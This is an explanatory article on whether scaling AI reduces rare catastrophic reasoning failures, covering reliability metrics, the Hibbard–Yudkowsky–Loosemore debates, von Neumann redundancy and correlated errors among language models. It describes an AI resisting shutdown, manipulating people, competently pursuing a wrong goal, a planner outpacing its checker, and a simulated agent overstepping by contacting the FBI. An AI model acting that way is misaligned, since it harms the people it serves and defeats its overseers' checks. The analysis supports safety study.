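# Whether Larger AI Systems Make Rare Catastrophic Reasoning Failures Less Likely

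## What counts as scale, as failure and as rare

AI systems trained with more computation on more data do better across a wide range of tasks. AI safety researchers, who study how AI might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, also worry about the occasional case in which a system that usually works well goes badly wrong. One argument is that larger systems are less likely to fail this way because they have more knowledge to weigh against any single faulty conclusion, so one bad inference about their goals is less likely to lead them astray. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "larger" refers to, what counts as a failure, and how often a failure can happen and still count as rare.

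### Language models, sampling, reasoning chains and agents

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model takes in text and computes a score for every possible next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model is a network of simple calculating units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how a training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. Further training with examples and rewards then adapts the model to particular uses.

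To write a reply, the software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. The pick usually involves a random draw, called sampling, and this is the plainest reason why the same question can get different answers. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-service system has four possible next moves on a refund request, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of move i, whose score is z_i, is

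p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator can usually choose. At T = 1 the system looks up the order with probability 63.7%, escalates the case with 20.2%, asks a clarifying question with 14.2% and denies the request with 1.9%. At T = 2 the chance of a denial is 7.9%. An unlikely and unwelcome action has become about four times as common, with the same model and the same request, because somebody changed one number.

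A model often gives different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 replies by a model to one request at temperature zero, among which there were 80 different versions. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put the physicist Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The replies differed because the number of requests the server processed together varied, which changed the order of some additions and hence the rounding. When the engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 replies matched.

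Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning chain, before giving a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground. A model without a reasoning chain answered "a sugar cube". A model with one considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked them against the clues and chose the coffee bean. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next token, so a sound early step improves the later ones, while a bad one can make them worse.

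An agent is a language model that acts as well as writes. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) defines the simplest version as a model that a program runs in a loop. The model's output calls a tool, such as a search engine or an email account, the result goes back into the model's input, and the loop repeats until the task is over. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds to its definition that agents work with little or no human oversight. Sampling matters more in agents than in chatbots, because an unlucky token that might only produce an odd phrase in a chatbot may cause an agent to issue a refund, and every later step then starts with the money gone.

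### Four kinds of scale

"Scale" can refer to at least four quantities. Most people think first of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, chiefly its weights. Scale can also mean the amount of data and computation used in training. For the models that use the most computation, training computation has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about two and a half times a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers can also use more computation while the model answers, on longer reasoning chains, several attempts at the same question or checking. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) credits much of the recent improvement in language models to a shift towards using computation this way. Finally, an operator can run more copies of the same model at once.

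These quantities often grow together, but not always. OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. So whether "the larger model did better" is true may depend on how size is measured.

The choice of measure matters to the argument about breakdowns. If knowledge protects a system from faulty conclusions, the protection should come mainly from parameters and training, which give the system its knowledge. A small model that reasons for an hour has more chances to notice a mistake, but it has no more facts to check against unless it can look things up. A thousand copies of one model hold no more knowledge than a single copy, and they do a thousand times as much work that could go wrong.

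### Capability and reliability

Suppose two systems each score 90% on a test. The steady system fails the same tenth of the questions every time, while the erratic system has a one-in-ten chance of failing each question. Running the test once is not enough to tell which system is which.

Repeating the test shows the difference between the two systems. Over three attempts at each question, the steady system gets 90% of the questions right at least once and 90% right every time. The erratic system gets 99.9% right at least once and 72.9% right every time. Over twenty attempts, the steady system's figures stay the same, while the erratic system gets only about 12% of the questions right every time. Statisticians call the consistent part of error bias and the part that varies between attempts variance. The steady system's owner can learn which questions not to give it, but asking it again doesn't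 help. Asking the erratic system again helps a lot, but it could still get any question wrong.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with a score. They compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the success rate over repeated runs, and average the results across tasks. The steady system scores 1 because its p is 0 or 1 on every task. The erratic system scores 0.64.

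Real systems fall between these extremes, and their ranking by average success can differ from their ranking by dependability. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks and every time on 17.60%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success, with 58.31%, but second by success on all 20 runs, with 46.89%. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test with incomplete or ambiguous instructions, two models tied at 49.0% for success on at least one of three runs under one condition, but their rates of success on all three were 25.5% and 31.3%. GPT-6 Astra came close to the pure steady system on one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analysis. Its at-least-once and every-time scores were the same there, so it failed all three attempts at any task it failed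 once.

Capability is what a system can do on a typical or best attempt. Reliability is how dependably it does the same thing on every attempt and under small changes of circumstance, such as a customer writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, measures capability by success on at least one attempt, while *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses average success. Both treat success on every attempt as reliability.

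A system can also be dependable but mediocre. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had five models each run a simulated vending-machine business three times. The results of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both varied by roughly 11% from run to run, but GPT-6.1 Sol finished with three times the assets.

### Failure rates and severity

A failure rate is hard to interpret without its unit. The rate per step is the probability that one action or one line of reasoning goes wrong. The rate per task is the probability that the whole job fails, which depends on the rate per step, the number of steps and whether the system catches its own errors. For a chatbot, the most suitable unit may be the conversation. The expected number of failures across all use is the rate per task multiplied by exposure, which is the number of tasks in which a failure could occur.

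Severity is a separate measure of how much harm a failure does once it occurs. Rabanser and colleagues use a standard engineering formula, in which risk is the probability of a violation times its expected severity. They exclude the result from their overall reliability score because an average would hide a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Aviation regulators similarly specify both a unit of exposure and a level of harm in their target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

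The figures below are invented. They assume that steps fail independently of one another and that one failed step spoils the task.

| | Older system | Newer system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per step | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Better |
| Steps per task | 10 | 50 | Longer tasks |
| Failure rate per task | about 1% | about 0.5% | Better |
| Tasks per month | 1,000 | 20,000 | More use |
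| Failed tasks per month | about 10 | about 100 | Worse |
| Average loss per failed task | $50 | $200 | Worse |

The newer system fails a tenth as often per step and half as often per task, but its owner sees ten times as many failures a month. The expected loss per task doubles, from 50 cents to a dollar, and the monthly loss rises from $500 to $20,000. The extra loss may be worth accepting for twenty times as many tasks, each five times as long, but nobody could learn of it from the failure rate alone. The longer tasks in the table are realistic, because the length of task that models can complete has been growing. Researchers track this length as a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes with a stated probability.

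A failure that occurs in one conversation in a million is rare for any one user, but across 100 million conversations a day it happens about 100 times daily. Statisticians call the far end of a distribution, where the unusual cases lie, its tail. In this subject, "tail" can refer either to unusual inputs, such as a request unlike anything in the training data, or to unusually harmful outcomes. The two meanings are easy to confuse, but an unusual input can lead to a harmless error and a very ordinary one to a disaster.

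### Slips, breakdowns and catastrophic failures

A hypothetical agent manages stock for a small grocery whose owner wants full shelves with little waste. The agent reads sales figures, places orders and arranges deliveries. One morning it records a delivery of 14 cartons of milk as 40. The evening count doesn't match, so the agent corrects the figure, and the next order is right. A small error like this, which the system corrects, is a slip.

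A month later a delivery fails, the milk shelf stands empty, and milk sales drop to zero. The agent infers that customers no longer want milk and stops ordering it, and each further day without sales seems to confirm the inference. This is a breakdown because the agent is still carrying out goal-directed reasoning, working out steps towards an aim and taking them, but the reasoning no longer serves what the owner wanted, even though each step follows from the one before.

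Suppose a manufacturer recalls a contaminated batch of infant formula. The agent treats the notice as another obstacle to keeping the shelves full and leaves the product on sale, and children die. That is a catastrophic failure, a breakdown whose harm is very large or cannot be undone. The faulty inference can be no stranger than the one about milk, because the severity of the harm depends on the product and on whether anyone steps in before the harm occurs.

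Failures similar to the milder cases have occurred in simulated businesses. In one AutoVend run, the agent GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four sites when only three units were left. The simulator rejected the orders, and the agent sent the three units to one site. Five days later it attempted the same four transfers and corrected them the same way. An error repeated like this may be more than a slip. Kimi K3 went further in another run. It bought an identical bundle of 21 products six times in about a month, including products with no recorded sales over that period, and ordered 80 more units of one item when 2,158 were already in the warehouse. Even so, the five models finished all 15 runs with more money than they started with.

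In an older experiment, Backlund and Petersson had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, run a single simulated vending machine. It had the highest average earnings of the models they tested, but in its shortest run it broke down completely. It acted as if its orders had arrived before they had, failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 daily fee continued. In another run with the same instructions, it had carefully tracked its stock and weekend sales. No real money was at stake, so the severity was zero.

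Anyone arguing that larger systems are safer needs to answer three questions, and evidence on one does not settle the others. The first is whether more parameters, more training or more computation while answering makes such failures less frequent per task. The second is whether that rate falls faster than the length and number of tasks grow. The third is whether the remaining failures do less harm than before. They could do more, because people tend to give more important work to systems that seldom fail.

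## The claim that more capacity prevents breakdowns

Researchers were arguing about whether a very intelligent machine could make a gross mistake about its aims long before anyone could test the idea on a language model. The argument started with a question about smiling faces, and it led to the claim that extra capacity protects against such mistakes.

### The smiley-face dispute

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed giving machines far more intelligent than people a built-in ability to recognise expressions of human happiness, and basing their values on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, criticised the proposal in a chapter that he circulated in 2006 and published in 2008. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes the main passages from both sides.

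Yudkowsky imagined engineers training a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. The training data includes no microscopic pictures of smiley faces, and the network may well put such pictures in the same class as real smiles. This does no harm while the AI is weak, because nobody is making them. Once the AI can build molecular machinery, it can fill the galaxy with them, and its classifier will label every one as human happiness. The AI seems to work throughout development and fails only after it has become smarter than its programmers.

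Hibbard replied that the story needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. The argument from capacity starts from this objection and holds that the same capacity that makes an AI dangerous should also let it see the mistake.

The two men continued the argument on public mailing lists in June 2006, in messages headed *Re: Two draft papers*. Yudkowsky (2006) told Hibbard that other AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that the chapter singled him out because he had published his. On 8 June, Hibbard (2006) challenged critics who thought that reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards, could succeed at intelligence but must fail at friendliness. He wrote that if they wanted to show this with an example, they should choose a suitable scenario. Yudkowsky thought the problem was general to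 learning from labelled examples and rewards, and that one could always appeal to some unspecified better algorithm. On 15 June, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem. Each had a point, because one badly trained classifier doesn't show that every learned goal will go wrong, and hoping for a better algorithm isn't evidence that it will work.

In 2011 Yudkowsky returned to the example and wrote that even a million training pictures may leave the AI classifying the molecular smiley face as a smile, because the simplest rule that fits the pictures need not exclude it. If the engineers do manage to exclude it, the AI fills the galaxy with as many real smiling faces as the available matter allows. A larger network with more data could plausibly correct the misclassification, but it would not prevent the second outcome, because in that case the network classifies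 every face correctly and the engineers have given it a bad goal.

The example also shows that whether an input is rare can depend on what the system does. A microscopic smiley face is an unusual input until a capable system starts searching for whatever its classifier scores highest, after which it could become the most common object in the galaxy.

### Loosemore's two designs

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist then at Wells College, agreed with Hibbard. In a 2014 paper, he criticized the smiley-face story and two others, one in which an AI puts everyone on a dopamine drip to make them happy and one in which it seizes resources and resists being switched off. He thought all three seemed plausible only because their writers assumed one kind of machine, which he called a "Canonical Logical AI".

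In such a machine, each basic symbol stands for something in the world, and logical rules combine the symbols into statements with some degree of truth. Goals are also statements of this kind. A separate part of the system breaks each goal into subgoals and picks the actions with the highest expected utility, a measure of how desirable their results are likely to be. If a goal statement is wrong, or the system derives something absurd from it, every later step is based on that error.

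Loosemore's alternative was a "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence". Its basic elements may have no clear meaning on their own. They keep changing state to satisfy weak constraints between them, each of which can be overridden when enough others conflict with it. Goals would work the same way, so no one statement of a goal could be a single point of failure.

In the logical design, the grocery agent stops ordering milk once it concludes that customers no longer want it. In the swarm design, the agent weighs that conclusion against everything else it has recorded, including that customers bought milk every day last year, the shelf is empty, a delivery failed, and breakfast cereal is still selling. To use invented numbers, if the faulty inference has a strength of 5 and each contrary fact has a strength of 1, three contrary facts are not enough to outweigh the inference, but twenty are more than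 enough.

Loosemore also criticized what he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", the assumption that an AI would treat its conclusions as beyond question. The programmers of the dopamine-drip machine tell it that its reasoning has gone wrong, and the story works only if it ignores them. Loosemore argued that a machine that intelligent would know that its concepts have imprecise boundaries, that new information can overturn old knowledge, that its probabilities contain errors and that it often has to stop a search early. He concluded that no intelligent system could know all this and still consider its conclusions infallible. He thought a logical AI faced with this contradiction would probably redesign itself as a swarm.

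That last step is the weakest part of the paper. A machine that accepts its own fallibility has a reason to check whether a dopamine drip would maximise pleasure, but a careful check might confirm that it would. The machine would drop the plan because the programmers meant something else by "happiness" only if it had a goal that already gave weight to what they meant.

Yudkowsky had considered adding such a goal in the form of code that checks plans against the programmers' intentions. He called it an extremely good idea, then objected that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why the AI would operate on them before asking permission if its instructions were to ask first. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper that Loosemore posted on the online forum LessWrong in 2015, adds that Yudkowsky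 had quietly put efficiency above every other consideration, and that a designer could rank it lower. This is a fair answer to the worry that an AI would skip the check to save effort. It helps less if the AI's goal is itself a high score for satisfaction, since altering the programmers would then be a way of passing the check.

As evidence, the 2014 paper counts no working general intelligences of the logical kind and about seven billion of the swarm kind, namely people. The longer version says more cautiously that nobody has built an artificial one. People show that a mind can cope with noise and muddled information without a neat list of goals, but they don't prove that such a mind will have good goals.

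Loosemore argued for a design and did not claim that a big system is safer than a small one. A large logical AI would have worried him as much as anyone. The claim about size extends his argument. If many weak constraints keep one error from prevailing, then more constraints should do it better.

### What Loosemore wrote about numbers of constraints

His earlier mailing-list posts come closer to the claim about size, though the first does not. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, Loosemore (2005) imagines a new AI that reads its own blueprint and finds that its only motive is curiosity. It could give itself any other motive. Loosemore thought it would lean slightly towards compassion, because most alternatives risked wiping out all sentient life, including itself. His argument depends on the AI's self-knowledge, and he doesn't mention how many constraints it has.

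Two months later Loosemore dismissed the idea of proving anything about an AI's behaviour. He compared it to trying to prove that no tree could evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf. He wanted to build small systems with different motivations, put them together in simple virtual worlds and look for signs of breakdown. Michael Wilson, another member of the list, quoted these passages and answered them one by one in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* (2005). He thought the experiments "ridiculously unsafe" and expected that trial and error with an AI's motives would probably get everyone killed. He also repeated a worry from the earlier discussion that a human-like AI might lose any safety advantage if it were not perfectly human-like.

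In a post of 2 February 2011, *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, Loosemore (2011) describes thinking as a soup of simple agents that try to settle into stable arrangements with their neighbours, while a diffuse set of motivational agents pushes the soup towards certain aims. He attributes the system's stability to "a very large number" of constraints that reinforce one another. He argues that a system that begins with broad empathy for people cannot develop a bizarre new motive that breaks many of these constraints, and that it always settles back. He predicts that such an AI would keep its original motives even when it redesigned itself. If a cosmic ray struck the hardware that holds those motives, he thinks the damage would be about as likely to produce violent ones as to leave a person with a working third arm.

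This is the closest he came to the modern claim, but the two still differ. The post gives no figure for "very large" and doesn't compare a system with a thousand constraints to one with a million. Loosemore also did not think people were safe, because evolution had given them selfish and aggressive motives as well as kind ones, and he meant to leave the selfish and aggressive ones out of the AI. Constraints would hold a cruel system to its motives as firmly as a kind one, so if extra size makes motives more stable, that helps only when the motives are good.

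If constraints reinforce one another, as he suggests, the whole set is hard to dislodge, but the constraints are not independent checks on one another. An error that got into enough of them at once, during training for example, would be as hard to dislodge as the truth.

### Hibbard's threshold for action

Hibbard's eventual position was more cautious than his reply about smiley faces might suggest. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014, revised 2015) starts from an idealised agent that can modify itself. If the agent has enough resources to compute its equations exactly, and interacts with the world only by observing and acting, it will never choose to change its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions.

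No real agent meets those conditions. Hibbard lists four ways in which his own proposed design departs from the ideal:

- It approximates its calculations, because its resources are limited.
- It judges actions with a learned model of their value, where the proof uses an exact calculation.
- The outside world can alter its hardware directly.
- It sometimes acts at random, so that rivals cannot predict it.

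Because no proof is available for a machine in the real world, he suggests estimating the probability that the agent will violate its design intention and finding ways to reduce it.

One of Hibbard's methods is to delay letting the AI act. A first-stage agent observes the world and builds a model of it, while safe substitutes act in its place. The designers estimate the errors caused by the agent's limited experience and computing power, and they let a second-stage agent act only when those errors are below a preset threshold. More data and computation should help reduce the errors. Hibbard therefore thinks capacity can be protective, but he wants someone to measure the protection before relying on it.

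However, an error estimate based on experience covers only the situations that experience included. Three years of grocery records with no failed delivery would produce a low error estimate but would not show what the agent will do when the milk lorry breaks down.

Hibbard (2003) also separated accuracy from values, arguing in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that an AI's learning and reasoning need only be accurate and that safety should be ensured through its values. His book makes the separation slightly less clear, because it argues that people cannot write their values down as rules and that the AI should learn them statistically. Better learning would then improve the values too, provided the training aims at them.

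The book also contains a reason to expect the opposite of the capacity claim. Hibbard compares a self-driving car with an imaginary company's server that talks to everybody through electronic companions and models how people influence one another. The car's model covers streets, signs and cyclists, and is too simple to represent a plan to manipulate humanity. Engineers can also spell out the car's cautious responses. The server's model of society is too complicated for its makers to follow, so they cannot specify safeguards in the same detail. If told to maximise profits, the server might avoid a harmful act that would bring legal trouble, then commit the same act once it found a way around the law.

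### The modern form, in five premises

For today's systems, the claim is usually that larger trained networks make fewer mistakes, so rare and serious mistakes should become less frequent along with common ones. The writer Gwern Branwen came close to this in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, in which he mainly argued that neural networks would keep becoming more capable as developers added parameters, data and computation. He also suggested why a small gain in average accuracy might matter a great deal. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug without dropping it, but people differ more in unusual decisions, a single one of which can lead to prison or death. If the last improvements in a network's predictions come from cases like these, they are worth more than their size suggests. This argument gives a reason to hope that progress extends to rare cases, but it doesn't measure how often large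 models break down.

Current language models look more like Loosemore's swarm than his logical machine in one respect, because what they have learned is spread over a vast number of weights and no line of code states their goal. But when a model writes out its reasoning, a single mistaken conclusion can have more influence than any single weight. So it is unclear how far, if at all, his argument applies to them.

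Put together from these sources, the argument needs five premises:

1. Faults inside a system are independent enough for its sound parts to outvote them.
2. A system that makes fewer errors on average also makes fewer errors in rare cases.
3. Breakdowns are failures of competence, and not the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.
4. Fewer errors per step mean fewer breakdowns per task.
5. Fewer breakdowns per task mean less total harm.

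The outvoting premise is Loosemore's contribution stated in numerical terms. A shared fault, meaning a single cause that makes several parts fail together, would undermine it. For example, twenty facts about milk sales are worth little if they all come from a till that stopped recording. The argument includes the premise about rare cases because developers mostly measure average error, which falls quite regularly as models grow, and a breakdown that happens once in a million conversations barely affects that average.

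The step from errors to tasks assumes that tasks stay about the same length, or at least that errors fall faster than tasks grow. The last premise makes a similar assumption about exposure and severity. Someone could drop that premise and still hold that larger systems break down less often per task. That would help in choosing between two models for one job, but a government couldn't tell from it whether total harm was rising or falling.

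The argument that more capacity prevents breakdowns can have value even if incompetence doesn't cause all of them. Suppose a system has 100 equally harmful breakdowns per million tasks, 90 from incompetence and 10 from a wrong goal. A larger model cuts the incompetent ones by nine tenths and leaves the number of wrong-goal ones unchanged. The total falls from 100 to 19, but more than half of the remaining breakdowns now come from a capable system working towards the wrong goal. If each of those does at least ten times as much harm as before, and each incompetent breakdown does the same harm as before, the total harm rises.

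### Understanding what the makers meant

In his reply about the smiley faces, Hibbard treats knowing what people mean by happiness and aiming at it as the same thing, though an AI could do the first without the second. Loosemore did the same when he argued that an AI confused enough to read "maximise human pleasure" in a twisted way would never have become powerful. His critics answered that the AI need not be confused. It could predict exactly what its makers would say about the dopamine drip, as a good swindler knows what his victim would say about the contract, and use that knowledge only for planning.

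This objection is logically correct. Inferring that a larger model is safer because it understands us better requires a further premise about how that understanding affects its choices. But the objection doesn't show that better understanding usually fails to make a model safer. Older discussions often assumed that programmers would have to fix the goal before the machine was clever enough to understand it. With language models the order is partly reversed. A model learns a great deal about what people mean from ordinary text before developers train its behaviour further, so they can build on an understanding that Yudkowsky's face classifier lacked. They still have to get the training to connect the behaviour to the right concept.

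In the 2015 LessWrong discussion of Loosemore's essay, readers raised cases at the edge of a concept, such as an AI that learns not to force people into anything but then manipulates them psychologically because nobody thought to forbid it. Loosemore replied that nobody would need to forbid it in a system with a huge number of weak constraints. The system would automatically put manipulation in the same category as force, he argued, because manipulation involves intentional deception, deception is connected with harm, and harm is connected with unfriendliness.

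Another objection was that an AI's concepts would probably be too complicated for people to understand. Loosemore didn't think this mattered much. He expected that if people and the AI both formed their concepts from masses of weak constraints, the meanings would converge without anyone inspecting them.

Loosemore's answer about manipulation explains well how a system might *recognise* manipulation, and present-day models do seem to draw roughly this kind of connection. It doesn't explain how that recognition would affect the system's behaviour. The system's associations around friendliness would prevent the manipulation only if they also determined its actions, as his design stipulates. One commenter suspected that Loosemore would accept that recognising an error need not lead a system to correct it, but would deny that anyone could get a badly connected AI to work. Another noted that he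 seemed to assume a unified AI, in which contradictory beliefs could not coexist. A further remark was that engineers have built countless systems that bring about some result in the world, such as thermostats, and that it is hard to say what a thermostat that aimed at the truth about temperature would be.

The disagreement is partly about what engineers will build. A system of many weak constraints might be safe because no part of it pushes the whole towards one objective. But a company that wanted more output could add such a part, and the resulting system might sell better. The added part would again be a single point of failure, and it would direct a larger network.

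### Safe at one size and unsafe at another

The five premises also account only for growth's effect on the error rate. In the 2018 essay *Robustness to Scale*, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a plan for safe AI should keep working, or at least fail gently, when the system's capability changes. He meant capability from any source, including more parameters or more training.

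He distinguished three ways for a plan to fall short. One is that the plan depends on the AI not being too powerful. The smiley-face AI is an example, because its classifier causes no trouble until the AI can manufacture its own inputs. Or suppose the grocery agent is scored on how full the shelves are and can also set prices. A weak agent orders sensible amounts of stock, but a stronger one may discover that it can keep the shelves full by charging $40 for a carton of milk. The stronger agent has made no reasoning error, and testing the weak agent would not have revealed the problem.

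A safety plan may also depend on the AI being powerful *enough*. The capacity claim does, because it relies on the system knowing enough to notice its own faulty conclusions. If safety comes from that knowledge, a smaller and cheaper model in the same job doesn't have the same protection. Systems of intermediate ability may be able to place orders, sign contracts or write software without yet knowing enough to see when one of their aims has become absurd. The claim could be true of very large systems without giving any reason to trust the ones that come before them.

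Finally, a plan may depend on two parts of a system being evenly matched. If one part proposes actions and another checks them, as in the checking code that Yudkowsky and Loosemore argued over, it matters which improves faster. If the planner gets ten times better at finding profitable schemes and the checker gets only twice as good at spotting bad ones, more bad schemes may get through than before, even though the system has more capacity and its average results may well be better. One would have to test the planner against the checker again at the new size to find out whether the system is safer.

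## Redundancy and shared faults

The first premise of the capacity argument is that a system's faults are independent enough for its sound parts to outvote them. The arithmetic behind it is encouraging. Suppose three parts each work out the same yes-or-no answer, each is wrong 1% of the time, and the system goes with the majority. The majority is wrong only when at least two parts are wrong at once. If the parts fail independently, the probability of that is

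3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about 0.03%. With five parts, three have to fail together, and the figure drops to about 0.001%. Every further pair of parts cuts the failure rate roughly thirtyfold.

### Von Neumann's unreliable voters

This calculation assumes that whatever counts the votes never fails. John von Neumann dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956. He asked how to build a dependable machine when every component sometimes malfunctions, including the ones that count the votes.

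His basic component is a "majority organ" with three input lines, whose output follows whatever at least two of the inputs carry. Each time it operates it fails with probability ε. To protect a network of such organs, the builder makes three copies of the whole network, feeds them the same data and passes their three results through one more majority organ. If each copy is wrong with probability η, the voted result is wrong with probability

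η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the chance that at least two copies are wrong. The rest of the formula accounts for errors in the voting organ, which can reverse a correct majority or, by luck, a wrong one.

If organs fail 1% of the time and copies are wrong 10% of the time, one vote reduces the error to 3.7%. More rounds of copying and voting reduce it to about 1.03% but no lower, because the last organ in the chain still fails 1% of the time. If the organs fail 20% of the time, the first vote raises the error from 10% to 22%, the second raises it to 27%, and further votes push it towards 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. Copying and voting can keep errors under control only if the organs' failure rate, ε, is below 1/6, or about 17%.

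That limit applies to the most favourable wiring. For networks in general, von Neumann's proof required each organ to fail less than 0.73% of the time. The construction also roughly triples the number of organs for every extra step in the calculation, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 organs, somewhat more than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

Von Neumann then described a method that needs fewer parts, called multiplexing, which replaces each line with a bundle of lines carrying the same signal. If at least 93% of the lines in a bundle fire, the bundle means yes. If at most 7% fire, it means no, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, extra organs push the bundle back towards all lines firing or none. No single organ decides the output, so the overall error can fall far below ε. For organs that fail 0.5% of the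 time, he calculated a malfunction rate of about 2.7% with 1,000 lines in a bundle, a few in a million with 5,000, and less than one in a billion with 10,000. In one of his examples, adding a quarter more lines made the machine 1,600 times as reliable. But if the organs fail more than about 1.07% of the time, no bundle is big enough to make the machine reliable.

This is good mathematical support for the capacity argument. Once the parts are better than some threshold, adding more of them increases reliability very quickly. But the result depends on the parts failing independently, and von Neumann himself said it was unrealistic to assume, as he had, that the probability of failure is constant and unaffected by time or earlier inputs. He also had to shuffle the lines between stages, because otherwise errors could build up instead of cancelling out. His example was a small circuit that fires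 at every second moment. One misfire shifts it from even moments to odd ones, and it stays shifted until it misfires again.

### What a shared fault does to the vote

Now suppose that, besides the independent 1%, a shared fault strikes every part at once 0.1% of the time.

| Parts voting | Failure rate, independent faults only | Failure rate with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
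| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10003% |

The total failure rate can't fall below 0.1%, no matter how many parts the builder adds. Voting is still well worthwhile, because a system of three parts fails about an eighth as often as a single part. But an engineer who assumed the parts fail independently would underestimate the five-part system's failure rate by a factor of about 100.

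The shared fault causes about 99% of the five-part system's failures but only about one in eleven of a single part's failures, so someone testing the parts one at a time might well treat it as minor.

### Programs written separately

Redundancy worked well for hardware because physical parts wear out more or less separately. Software faults are design mistakes rather than wear, so every copy of a program has the same faults. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the success of redundant hardware therefore does not automatically carry over to software.

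N-version programming is a form of redundancy in which several people write a program separately from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently, using 27 written by people at two universities. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, each version went through a million automated tests, and many failed in exactly the same way on the same input. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level for the problem they had set, as the versions tended to fail together. A follow-up by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, adds that the versions were individually extremely reliable.

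Programmers who have never met can make the same mistake if the specification is vague or a special case is easy to forget.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* by accusing them of inaccuracy. The original conclusion was fairly narrow, since it concerned one programming problem. It undermines any calculation of how much voting helps, but it doesn't show that voting is useless. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that where failures must be extremely rare, no feasible experiment can establish that versions fail independently. They also thought the informal arguments for independence were too weak to justify assuming it.

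The main drawback of N-version programming used to be cost, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people experimenting with the method again now that language models write programs cheaply. But if one model writes all the versions, they may well have more in common than the programs written by 27 people did.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

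An obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how different such models are. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford.

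Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two picked the *same* wrong answer. They left out the other questions because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 80% of questions, whatever mistakes they make. On Helm, where each question has three wrong answers, the models picked the same one 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random picking. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random picking.

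Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models did too, even after allowing for those similarities. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models, while coming from the same company added only about 2 points. On the Hugging Face data, a shared architecture added nearly 8 points and higher accuracy about 5.

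Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They used a different measure, which adjusts for each model's accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and uses the probabilities a model gives to all the options rather than only its final choice.

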